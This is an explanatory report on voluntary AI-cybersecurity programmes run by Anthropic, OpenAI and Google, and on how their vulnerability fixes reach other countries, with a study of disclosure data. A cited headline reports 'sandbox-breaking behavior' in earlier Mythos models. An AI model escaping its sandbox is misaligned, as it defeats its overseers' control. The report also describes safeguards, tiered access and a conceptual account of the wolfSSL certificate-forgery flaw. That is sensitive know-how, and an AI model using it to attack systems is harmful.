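# Voluntary safety programmes of frontier AI developers and what they do for other countries

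## What voluntary safety programmes do frontier AI developers run?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable AI models, or models close to them. A few of these companies, most of them American, run safety programmes that the law does not require. The best documented of these programmes concern software security. By 2026, the leading models could find flaws in code that human reviewers and automated tests had missed for decades. Fortune (2026) reported that one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security.

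Attackers can use the same skill to find flaws in a company's software and break in before the company repairs them. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that trained Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledged this risk when it announced its main security programme. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) warns that such capabilities will soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely.

People in every country use the same operating systems and web browsers, but a developer whose model can find flaws in them is based in a single country. That country is the developer's home jurisdiction, where the law and government have direct authority over it. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, it is the United States. A hospital in Nairobi may depend on the same operating system as a hospital in Chicago, but the Kenyan government has no comparable authority over the company whose model can find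 flaws in that system.

A voluntary programme is a safety measure that a developer designs and runs without being required to by law or treaty, and that it can change by its own decision. Anthropic, for example, reorganised its programme within six months of launching it.

### How a flaw gets found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices rely on. Programs use this freely available code to encrypt a connection and check who is at the other end. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to gain access, steal data or stop a system. The model then wrote an exploit, which is code that makes use of a vulnerability. With this exploit, an attacker could forge the digital certificates used to confirm a website's identity and put up a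 fake bank site that looked genuine to the bank's customers.

Until wolfSSL's developers learned of the flaw, it was a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker. Security specialists also use the term for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting when it becomes public. wolfSSL now has a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only the devices on which somebody installs it.

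That delay is why finders do not publish at once. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, the person or group that looks after the software, and publishes after a set time. Anthropic follows the usual industry timetable of 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the patch comes sooner. A disclosed flaw normally gets a public number under a scheme called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The wolfSSL flaw is CVE-2026-5194, and an administrator anywhere in the world can look up that number to see whether a given system needs the patch.

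Coordinated disclosure also limits what outsiders can check. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published at launch only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the written details. The public has to take these findings on trust until Anthropic releases the details. Anyone can then confirm that the details match the hash and that the company had them at launch.

### Project Glasswing, April to November 2026

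Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven partner organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation. It gave them, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose hacking ability, according to Anthropic, came from its general strength in coding and reasoning. Anthropic expected partners to use the model to search their code for flaws, test finished programs without looking at the source code, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on one's own systems. It did not plan to release the model to the public. This is called restricted access, where a developer offers a model, or a less guarded version of it, only to organisations it has approved.

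Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which let participants run the model without paying, and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. Of the cash, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two projects that help secure open-source software, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word). At those prices, $100 million buys 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. The $100 million values the credits at list price, and supplying them probably cost Anthropic much less.

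By the update of 22 May the emphasis had moved. Partners were finding flaws faster than anyone could verify and patch them, and Anthropic began to put out tools that did not depend on Mythos. Claude Security, a product for business customers, scans a company's code with a publicly available model and proposes fixes. Anthropic had also started a first, smaller Cyber Verification Program, which switched off certain safeguards for security professionals with legitimate work to do. (Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests.)

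Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best defensive tools. It said a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

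A week later Anthropic released one anyway, with restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported on 9 June that the public would get a model called Fable 5, while approved users would get the less restricted Mythos 5. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 would also refuse some legitimate security work. Anthropic still had no reliable way to tell defenders from attackers by their requests, so it blocked most of what either might ask for. The same month, the US government interrupted access to both models with an export-control order, which limits the technology foreigners can receive.

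The next step, on 21 August, was to let defenders use the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when users can type instructions directly to the model, because a malicious user can steer it. It argues that a user who receives only a finished product, such as a suggested patch or a security alert, has much less control over the model. Anthropic therefore built Mythos 5 into Claude Security and began working with security vendors to build it into their products in the same way. It also set up a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software.

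On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing and its earlier verification scheme into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and that the programme reduces this blocking for professionals Anthropic has vetted. The programme has three tiers. Defense Access covers incident response, analysing malicious software, and checking whether a suspected vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks, including writing exploits. Specialized Access extends to tests on systems such as power grids and flight control, and Anthropic reviews applicants for this tier with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibit some activities for everyone, including extortion,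 denial-of-service attacks and physical damage.

The tiers differ greatly in practice. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) summarises a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. Without membership of the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point and the model completed four. With Red Team Access, they stopped none and the model completed 34. The test had only ten challenges and Anthropic evaluated its own model, but a gap between four and 34 is unlikely to be due to chance. An organisation with Defense Access has something much weaker than the model that the first Glasswing partners received.

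On 8 October Anthropic (2026) announced its Cyber Mission, conceding that Glasswing had not "achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The mission includes OSS Scanner, which gives regular free scans to open-source projects that opt in, and a programme that sends models, engineers and threat research to defenders of the control systems behind power, water and transport. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. It has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but differs in its safeguards and in who may use it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists prices starting at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about two-thirds below the April price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also set stricter login requirements for Defense Access, starting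 on 15 December.

At the launch in April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together private and public organisations might be the ideal home for this kind of work in the medium term. It seems to have moved away from that idea, since in October it merged Glasswing into a programme of its own.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme has much the same design. It checks the identity and purpose of people who want to use OpenAI's models for security work, and lets those who pass do more with them. In May 2026 the company launched Daybreak, a wider programme that includes the scheme. (TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* dates the launch to June.) The most capable option at launch was GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for specialised work under controlled conditions. In an earlier post quoted by CyberScoop,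 OpenAI said it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". That is in some tension with OpenAI approving the users of its strongest tools, though its stated aim was to let in as many legitimate defenders as it could.

Since August, Daybreak has had two levels. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work such as code review and incident response, and Daybreak Red is for penetration tests and other attacks that the system's owner has authorised. Organisations can also benefit without being approved themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM, Cisco and Cloudflare, that may use the company's models on behalf of their customers. Only the partner has access to the models, which is close to the arrangement Anthropic announced eleven days later.

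OpenAI runs Patch the Planet, a programme for open-source software, with the security firm Trail of Bits. Experts check the models' findings, write patches and test them, and maintainers decide which patches to include. More than 30 projects, including Python and cURL, had signed up by June, according to ITPro. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page now lists 65 projects under review. OpenAI's credits and direct support for open-source maintainers total $17 million, according to the same page.

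OpenAI also made the largest commitment in the field. In September it pledged $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, training and technical help, with priority for defenders short of resources. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, described the initiative as global. As with Anthropic's credits, much of the value is the company's own service. OpenAI intends the support to be used over six months, so it will end in about March 2027 unless the company renews it.

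Google started earlier. Its Big Sleep agent, an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, searches software for unknown vulnerabilities. According to SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind’s New AI Agent Finds and Fixes Vulnerabilities*, Google has reported that Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and thwarted attempts to exploit it. On 6 October 2025 Google's research laboratory DeepMind presented CodeMender, which finds flaws, patches them, and rewrites older code so that whole classes of flaw can no longer occur. Google DeepMind (2025) said that in six months of development CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. It was still a research project at that date. Open-source maintainers received proposed fixes, so they could benefit without applying to Google for a model.

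| Developer | Programme | Start | What the developer offers | Form of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Project Glasswing | 7 April 2026; part of the Cyber Verification Program since 6 October | Claude Mythos models, up to $100M in credits | Approved organisations use the model directly |
| Anthropic | Cyber Verification Program | Spring 2026; three tiers since 6 October | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks | Vetted users work with the model directly, within their tier |
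| Anthropic | OSS Scanner | 8 October 2026 | Free, regular scans of open-source code | Projects opt in and receive findings |
| OpenAI | Daybreak, including Trusted Access for Cyber | May 2026 (Trusted Access is older) | Cyber models, code scanning, $1B in subsidised access and support | Verified users work with the model directly; others receive results through partners |
| Google | Big Sleep | Before October 2025 | A search for unknown vulnerabilities | Google runs the agent |
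| Google | CodeMender | Announced 6 October 2025 | Patches and rewritten code | Open-source projects receive proposed fixes |

### Measures that work by keeping the model from attackers

All of these programmes give defenders a capability. Developers also take voluntary measures that make their models less useful to attackers, and these count as safety initiatives too.

The bluntest voluntary safety measure is to withhold a release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that wants to sell its model widely has to rely on safeguards instead. In Fable 5.2, classifiers, which are automated filters that sort requests by risk, flag requests for work such as penetration testing or writing exploits. When they block a request, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. Developers sometimes let governments test these filters. Anthropic gave early versions of its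 classifiers to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and their testers found a range of weaknesses, some before the models went on sale and some after.

Filters miss some misuse, so developers also monitor how customers use their models and close the accounts of those they catch. Anthropic keeps data from the use of its Mythos models for 30 days by default for this purpose. Under the rules of the Cyber Verification Program, it can also narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A ban protects people only against what that user would have done with that model, but threat reports can help more widely. In them, a developer publishes what it has learned about an attack or a group of attackers that used its models, so that defenders with no connection to the company can look for the same signs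 on their own networks.

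## How can a programme run in one country protect people in another?

A flaw in widely used software exists in every country where people run that software, so a fix written in one country can protect users in all the others. The AI developer rarely delivers that protection itself. It controls the search for flaws, but engineers, volunteers, equipment makers and administrators then have to act in turn, and many of them are abroad and have no connection to the programme. How many of these groups must act depends on who uses the model and whose software they check.

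### Vendors that sell worldwide

The simplest case is a software company that has access to the model and sells its product in many countries. Its engineers run the model on their code, check which findings are real, then write and test a fix and release it as an update. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox normally updates itself, so users in Peru get such fixes at about the same time as users in California.

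Some fixes require even less of the user. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare runs those systems itself, so a repair covers its customers in every country as soon as the company makes it. Network equipment and business databases are harder to fix because the customer's own administrators usually have to test the update and find a time when they can interrupt the service.

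This route fails if the customer never installs the update or still runs a version the vendor no longer supports. It also does nothing for products whose makers have no access to the model. A tax office that runs on locally written software, for example, gains little from a safer Firefox. These products may benefit indirectly, however. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that independent researchers moved their searches from the Glasswing partners' code to other companies' code after the launch.

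### Open-source code

An AI developer can search open-source software for flaws itself, because anyone may read the code. By May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects. The people who benefit do not have to apply for anything. Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard lists a high-severity flaw in DHIS2, a system that health ministries in many low- and middle-income countries use to manage health data (Anthropic, 2026). It also lists flaws in the Linux kernel and the office suite LibreOffice.

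Protecting users takes more steps in this case. Outside security firms or Anthropic's staff reproduce most of the important findings and write reports. The maintainer must then confirm the flaw and release a corrected version. Companies that have built the code into their products must adopt that version and ship an update, which users must install.

Patching by maintainers is an early bottleneck. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity bug, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629. Those patches fixed the software at the source, but users still had to install them.

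### Access for organisations abroad

Neither of these routes protects the software that a foreign power company or bank has written for itself. To find flaws in that software, the organisation needs access to the model or a contractor who has it. An organisation seeking its own access applies to the developer, meets the developer's security requirements, uses the model to check its systems and fixes the flaws it finds. According to Anthropic, the roughly 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June included power, water, healthcare and communications providers.

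An organisation with direct access to the model can use it for more than patching, such as checking new code before release. At one partner bank, the model helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account.

This route to protection has few steps because the same organisation finds the flaw, fixes it and runs the repaired system. Anthropic gives this as a main reason why customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, much faster than open-source maintainers did. But the organisation must first gain access to the programme, and it needs staff who can assess the model's findings and fix the flaws. Its access also lasts only as long as the developer and the developer's government allow it.

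A member organisation and the people it serves get most of the benefit, unless it also supplies software to others, as many of those that joined in June do. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it did not publish the new members' names, so outsiders cannot tell which populations benefited.

### Tools and advice

Developers and their partners also share what they have learned. Cisco published the specification for its AI-based security testing system so that others could build something similar. Anthropic offers the tools it built with its partners, including one that maps a codebase and writes up the findings, but only to qualifying customers who request them.

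Anthropic's advice is open to everyone, so a hospital in any country can follow it without permission. Anthropic tells software makers to release fixes faster and network defenders to test and install them faster. It also recommends older precautions, such as secure default settings, a second login factor and detailed logs, because these help even when a patch arrives late.

The hospital then has to do all the work, which requires people with the time and skill. Anthropic concedes that none of the advice is new. An organisation that ignored it for ten years because it had no security staff will still lack the staff to follow it after Anthropic's blog post.

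### The wolfSSL flaw, from discovery to a router

The flaw in wolfSSL, the encryption library described in the previous section, shows how these steps work together. Anthropic itself found the flaw by scanning open-source code. Its technical report, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, dates the discovery to 26 March 2026, twelve days before Anthropic announced Glasswing.

When a device connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate stating that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that bank, signed by a trusted organisation called a certificate authority. To check the signature, the device computes a fingerprint of the certificate, called a hash, and tests whether the authority's signature matches it. wolfSSL's code took the hashing method from the certificate, which an attacker can write, and the signature test from the authority's key. It never checked that the two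 belonged together, and when they didn't, it could skip the hash and still accept the signature. An attacker could then forge a certificate for any site using only the authority's public key, which is available to everyone.

Anthropic sent wolfSSL its report and a proposed patch on the day of the discovery, and wolfSSL acknowledged the report the same day. The fixed version, 5.9.1, came out thirteen days later, on 8 April. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-344)* (2026) told administrators on 13 April to update, and ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* later reported the flaw to readers in Thailand. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which noted no exploitation as of 21 April.

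Anthropic held back its technical report until 2 June, 55 days after the patch. The delay gave users some time to install the patch, but attackers could already learn about the flaw in other ways. The release notes, which Openwall (2026) carried on its security mailing list in April, described the missing checks. Since the code is open, a skilled attacker could also compare the old and new versions to see what had changed.

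The number of devices at risk is unknown. The company behind wolfSSL claims that it is used in more than 5 billion applications and devices, according to Clubic's *wolfSSL corrige une faille de sécurité critique* (2026), but only some of them were exposed. The flaw affected copies of wolfSSL that checked certificates and had particular combinations of signature methods switched on. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5194* gives the example of MariaDB, a database that comes bundled with wolfSSL but was not affected in Red Hat's version, which is built with a different library. Each manufacturer has to check its own products for the flaw, which buyers usually cannot do themselves.

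OpenWrt (2026), an open-source project that makes an operating system for routers, included wolfSSL 5.9.1 in its release of 7 May, 29 days after the fix. Users of its older 24.10 series got version 5.9.1 in a release that moved wolfSSL through four versions at once and also closed flaws with CVE numbers from 2025. Neither changelog mentions CVE-2026-5194. OpenWrt lists only the version number for that update, so an administrator has to know already that 5.9.1 contains the fix.

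Many people cannot install OpenWrt's release directly, because their router runs the manufacturer's own version of the system. In *OpenWRT 25.12.3 fixes many CVE's*, a thread on the user forum of the router maker GL.iNet, owners complained that the firmware for their models was well behind. Only a few customers complained, and the thread does not establish that their routers use wolfSSL. But Clubic explains that wolfSSL is often part of a device's built-in software, so the owner has to wait for the manufacturer or another supplier to provide an update.

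The update alone was not enough for some users. wolfSSL's *Guidance for FIPS Customers* (2026) addresses companies that use a special build of the library to meet a US government cryptography standard. Companies whose programs call the signature check directly may remain exposed until they add a check to their own code.

Router owners need to keep installing updates. *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 30 September that wolfSSL had patched about a dozen more vulnerabilities, so a router that was fully up to date in May was out of date again by October.

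### Why the fix is open to all and the model is not

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. A published fix for open-source software comes close to this. An engineer in Bangkok can download wolfSSL 5.9.1 without wolfSSL's approval, and her download leaves no less for anyone else. Access to Claude Mythos meets neither condition, because Anthropic can refuse an applicant or close an account, and every scan uses computing power that is then unavailable to other users.

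Protection also depends on how people's efforts combine. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the island is only as safe as its weakest link. He contrasted this with several batteries firing at a single missile headed for a city. One hit saves the city, and the other shots add nothing. He called this kind of protection a best-shot good.

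Finding a flaw is close to a best-shot good, because once one person has found it and reported it to the maintainer, a second discovery adds almost nothing. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, pointed to an OpenSSL flaw that another firm, AISLE, had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck also noticed several entries in Anthropic's records where the patch seemed to predate the report. Anthropic's total therefore somewhat overstates what it added. But the same logic explains why a programme in one country can help others so much, since Kenya and Thailand do not each need to find the wolfSSL flaw if somebody finds it before attackers do.

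Most of the benefit of installing an update, by contrast, goes to whoever installs it, so two countries with the same free patch can end up with very different levels of protection. An unpatched router in Lagos does not undo the patch on a router in Lyon, although criminals may take over the Lagos router and use it to attack the one in Lyon. Hirshleifer's sea wall is a better comparison for a single company's network, where one neglected machine may let an attacker reach the others.

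Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) helps explain why people install fewer updates than would be good for everyone. In his model, each person weighs their own costs against their own benefits. Where safety depends on the weakest link, the person with the least to gain relative to the cost sets the level of safety for everyone. Where it depends on everyone's total effort, the person with the most to gain does the work and the others free ride. A router owner has to spend an evening installing a free patch, while part of the damage from a hijacked router falls on strangers. A better bug-finding model does not make the patch quicker to install.

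### A worked example with two countries

The share of a country's exposure that the programme removes is the product of three other shares: the share of the country's exploitable flaws that lie in software the programme covers, the share of those flaws that are found and fixed, and the share of affected systems on which the fix is installed.

The numbers below are invented. Country A mostly uses products from large international vendors and updates them promptly. Country B uses more local and unsupported software and updates slowly.

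| Case | Flaws in covered software | Found and fixed | Systems updated | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Country B | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Country A, every covered flaw found and fixed | 80% | 100% | 90% | 72% |
| Country B, every covered flaw found and fixed | 50% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Country B, updating as well as A | 50% | 50% | 90% | 22.5% |

The programme finds the same share of covered flaws for both countries, yet A gets more than three times as much protection as B. Even if the model found every covered flaw and maintainers fixed them all, B's protection would rise only to 20%. B would be slightly better protected if it kept the imperfect model but updated its systems as reliably as A does. Better searching also widens the gap in protection between the two countries, from 26 percentage points to 52, because each newly found flaw helps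 A more than B.

The formula counts every flaw equally, although one flaw that lets attackers forge certificates can matter more than a hundred minor bugs. It also counts a system updated after ten months the same as one updated overnight. Multiplying the shares is correct only if they are independent. The offices that run covered software may also be the ones that update promptly, in which case the true figure is higher.

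Attackers also choose their targets. If 36% of the openings close, attackers can move to the other 64%, and the number of successful attacks may hardly fall. It may also fall by more than 36% if attackers would have used the openings that closed. Mosk similarly argues that finding a flaw is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and exploited it.

The formula's most serious omission is that it counts the protection of systems nobody updates as zero, when a published fix can leave them worse off than before because attackers can use it to find the flaw. In Country B, nobody updates 60% of the systems affected by each fixed flaw.

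## Has early access to a frontier model made software safer?

In the example of Country A and Country B, companies and maintainers find and fix half of the flaws in covered software. The true share is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains. Companies can count the flaws they find, and outsiders can count the flaws that become public, but neither count directly shows whether attackers have fewer ways in than before.

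### What the companies report

Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the standard scale. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model, Opus 4.6. Cloudflare thought the newer model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

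All of these figures come from the companies, and Anthropic sells the model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic released no details and asked the public to trust it. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only Anthropic's reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes its own product, the fix does not appear in Anthropic's public records.

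The partners' published patches are a better guide to later months than their announcements. Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by 10 November, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A year earlier it averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft says AI helped it find and fix so many.

Even these counts depend on the method. Krebs on Security counted 1,093 flaws in November's batch, while *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) put the total at 1,235. The difference of 142 equals the number of flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser, which shares most of its code with Google's Chrome. *同比增 1860.32%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the Edge figure and lists Microsoft's monthly totals, which rose from 165 in April to 206 in June, 622 in July and 1,411 in October.

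Microsoft was a launch partner, so it had the model at least three months before most of the increase. It may have needed that time to check and fix the flaws it found. But newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also come out by July, and a patch total does not show which tool found each flaw.

### The rise in published flaws

The increase goes well beyond Microsoft. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that 21 large software and hardware makers and open-source projects published about 1,550 serious flaws in June and about 2,500 in July. Their monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview was about 490.

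Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) covers every flaw with a CVE number, whoever published it:

| Month | High or critical severity | All flaws |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 1,636 | 3,548 |
| October 2025 | 1,718 | 4,235 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | 5,923 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 | 7,815 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 | 12,252 |
| October 2026 | 8,491 | 17,004 |

The total quadrupled in a year, and the number of serious flaws rose almost fivefold. On 1 July, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, relayed a forecast of roughly 66,000 flaws for the whole year. By Epoch AI's count, the worldwide total for the year passed that number in September. The forecasters warned that more published flaws do not necessarily mean more risk.

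Mythos may not have caused the rise in published vulnerabilities. Publication was already speeding up in October 2022, before AI tools could have had much effect, according to Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*. The count also depends on the hundreds of organisations that issue CVE numbers, each of which decides what counts as a vulnerability and how many reports it can handle. When the Linux project began issuing its own numbers in February 2024, it added thousands of entries for bug fixes that might not have had numbers before.

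The Glasswing credits may also explain many of the discoveries, because they paid for a great deal of searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits, but that its advantage at finding flaws is much less clear. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that earlier AI scanners had already searched, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

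### Comparing firms with and without access

To separate the effect of access from the general rise in disclosures, researchers need to compare firms that had the model with similar firms that did not. Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, attempts this with a method called difference-in-differences. He measures how much disclosures changed over the same period at firms with and without access, and attributes the difference between the two changes to access.

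His data cover 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, almost all with CVE numbers. Thirteen American organisations form the group with access: the eleven launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, none of which could join later because Anthropic's terms bar them from its models. The main estimate uses the six months before and after the launch.

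The average firm with access disclosed 29 flaws a month before the launch and 116 after it, four times as many. The Chinese firms' combined disclosures rose 23%, from 157 a month to 193. If disclosures by the firms with access would otherwise have grown at the same rate, then by a rough calculation access multiplied them by about 3.2.

Mosk's main estimate is lower, a factor of 2.2. He reports this as an increase of about 120%, which equals about 36 more flaws per firm each month. He averages the proportional change across firms, so CrowdStrike, which hardly ever discloses a flaw, counts as much as Microsoft. When he gives more weight to firms with many disclosures, the factor is 3.1, close to the rough calculation.

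The calculation is valid only if the two groups would have grown by the same proportion without the programme. They may differ in size and habits as long as those differences stay constant. Mosk found no clear divergence between them in the months before the partners got access. He also repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect at that date, as expected if the assumption holds.

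| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms, to September 2026 | about 120% | 46% to 229% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for the partners' own growth trend since 2024 | 99% | 32% to 199% |
| Chinese firms, separating out the effect of Opus 4.6 | 63% | 3% to 158% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 40% | −5% to 107% |
| Chinese firms, invented launch a year earlier | −3% | −21% to 18% |

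(The intervals in all rows but the first follow from his standard errors.)

With only 13 firms in the group with access, the usual formulas can make a result look more certain than it is. Mosk therefore calculated the main interval in twelve ways, and in eleven of them it lies entirely above zero. The result also does not depend on any single firm. Leaving out Google lowers the estimate the most, but the estimate is still a doubling.

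Opus 4.6 makes more difference to the estimate. Anthropic released it to the public in February 2026, two months before the launch, and Chinese firms could not use it either. Separating out its effect cuts the effect Mosk attributes to Mythos by about half. He makes no similar adjustment for OpenAI's models, which Chinese firms also lacked. The main estimate is therefore best read as the effect of access to American frontier models in general, with Mythos as the most capable of them.

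The 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, seem a better match because they could buy the same public models. The estimated effect relative to them is only 40%, and it could be zero. Mosk ends this comparison in May because some of these firms may have joined the programme in June. The comparison therefore covers two months after the launch, and in those months the increase relative to Chinese firms was also small.

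However, at least one of the 26 firms in the comparison group, Cloudflare, already had the model. On 22 May, Anthropic reported what Cloudflare had found with Mythos Preview. There may be others, because Anthropic gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations at the launch. If firms in the comparison group had the model, the 40% estimate is probably too low.

### What kind of flaws, and who found them

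The doubling included serious flaws. High-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose the most, to about two and a half times the earlier level. Flaws that an attacker can use over the internet without a password roughly doubled, as did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check. To find a flaw of this last kind, a model has to infer what the program is meant to do.

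The firms do not seem to have been working through a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change.

The firms' own security teams found 32 flaws per firm each month after getting access, up from four. This is the best evidence in the study that the model itself helped, since these teams were the ones using it. Their additional finds account for about a third of the total increase. But individual researchers with no known employer, who did not have Mythos, also increased their reports to the same firms, from 11 a month to 33. Part of the doubling therefore has a cause other than access to the model. Other AI tools may have helped these researchers, or the publicity may have drawn them in.

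Published flaws are also an incomplete measure of what firms find. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly one month. Many of those were still unpatched. Others will never get a CVE number, because companies often fix their own online services without publishing the flaws. Cloudflare reported 2,000 bugs in May, but Mosk's data show no published flaws for it in April or May.

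### Whether fixing kept up

Mosk tested whether firms with access took longer to fix each flaw, as might be expected if their engineers had twice as many to deal with. He used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them on to vendors. It records when it reported each flaw and publishes an advisory once the vendor has a fix. Before the launch, firms with access typically took about 110 days. Afterwards they were no slower relative to other vendors, and his figures rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

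He then looked at how quickly Linux distributions such as Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE pass fixes on to their users. Their security teams did not have the model, but their median time to ship a fix for one of these flaws stayed at one day. Ubuntu and SUSE come from European companies, so at least some organisations abroad kept up with the extra fixes.

Both tests cover only flaws that became public. A firm could fix those as quickly as ever while thousands of undisclosed flaws waited to be fixed. Mosk acknowledges this and suggests that the shortage of people to fix flaws may be holding back disclosure.

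### Whether attackers lost anything

Safer software should give attackers fewer flaws to use. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws in the 13 firms' products within a month of publication. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms after the launch (95% interval 0.1 to 1.8). Most of the fall came from zero-days that attackers were already using at publication.

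A fall in the share of published flaws that attackers use may only reflect a larger total. Suppose a company publishes 500 flaws one month and attackers use seven of them, or 1.4%. If it publishes 1,000 the next month and attackers again use seven, the share halves, but its customers face as many attacks as before.

The 13 firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk found no significant change in this number relative to the 26 non-Chinese firms, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. The comparison again ends with flaws published in May. He calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established.

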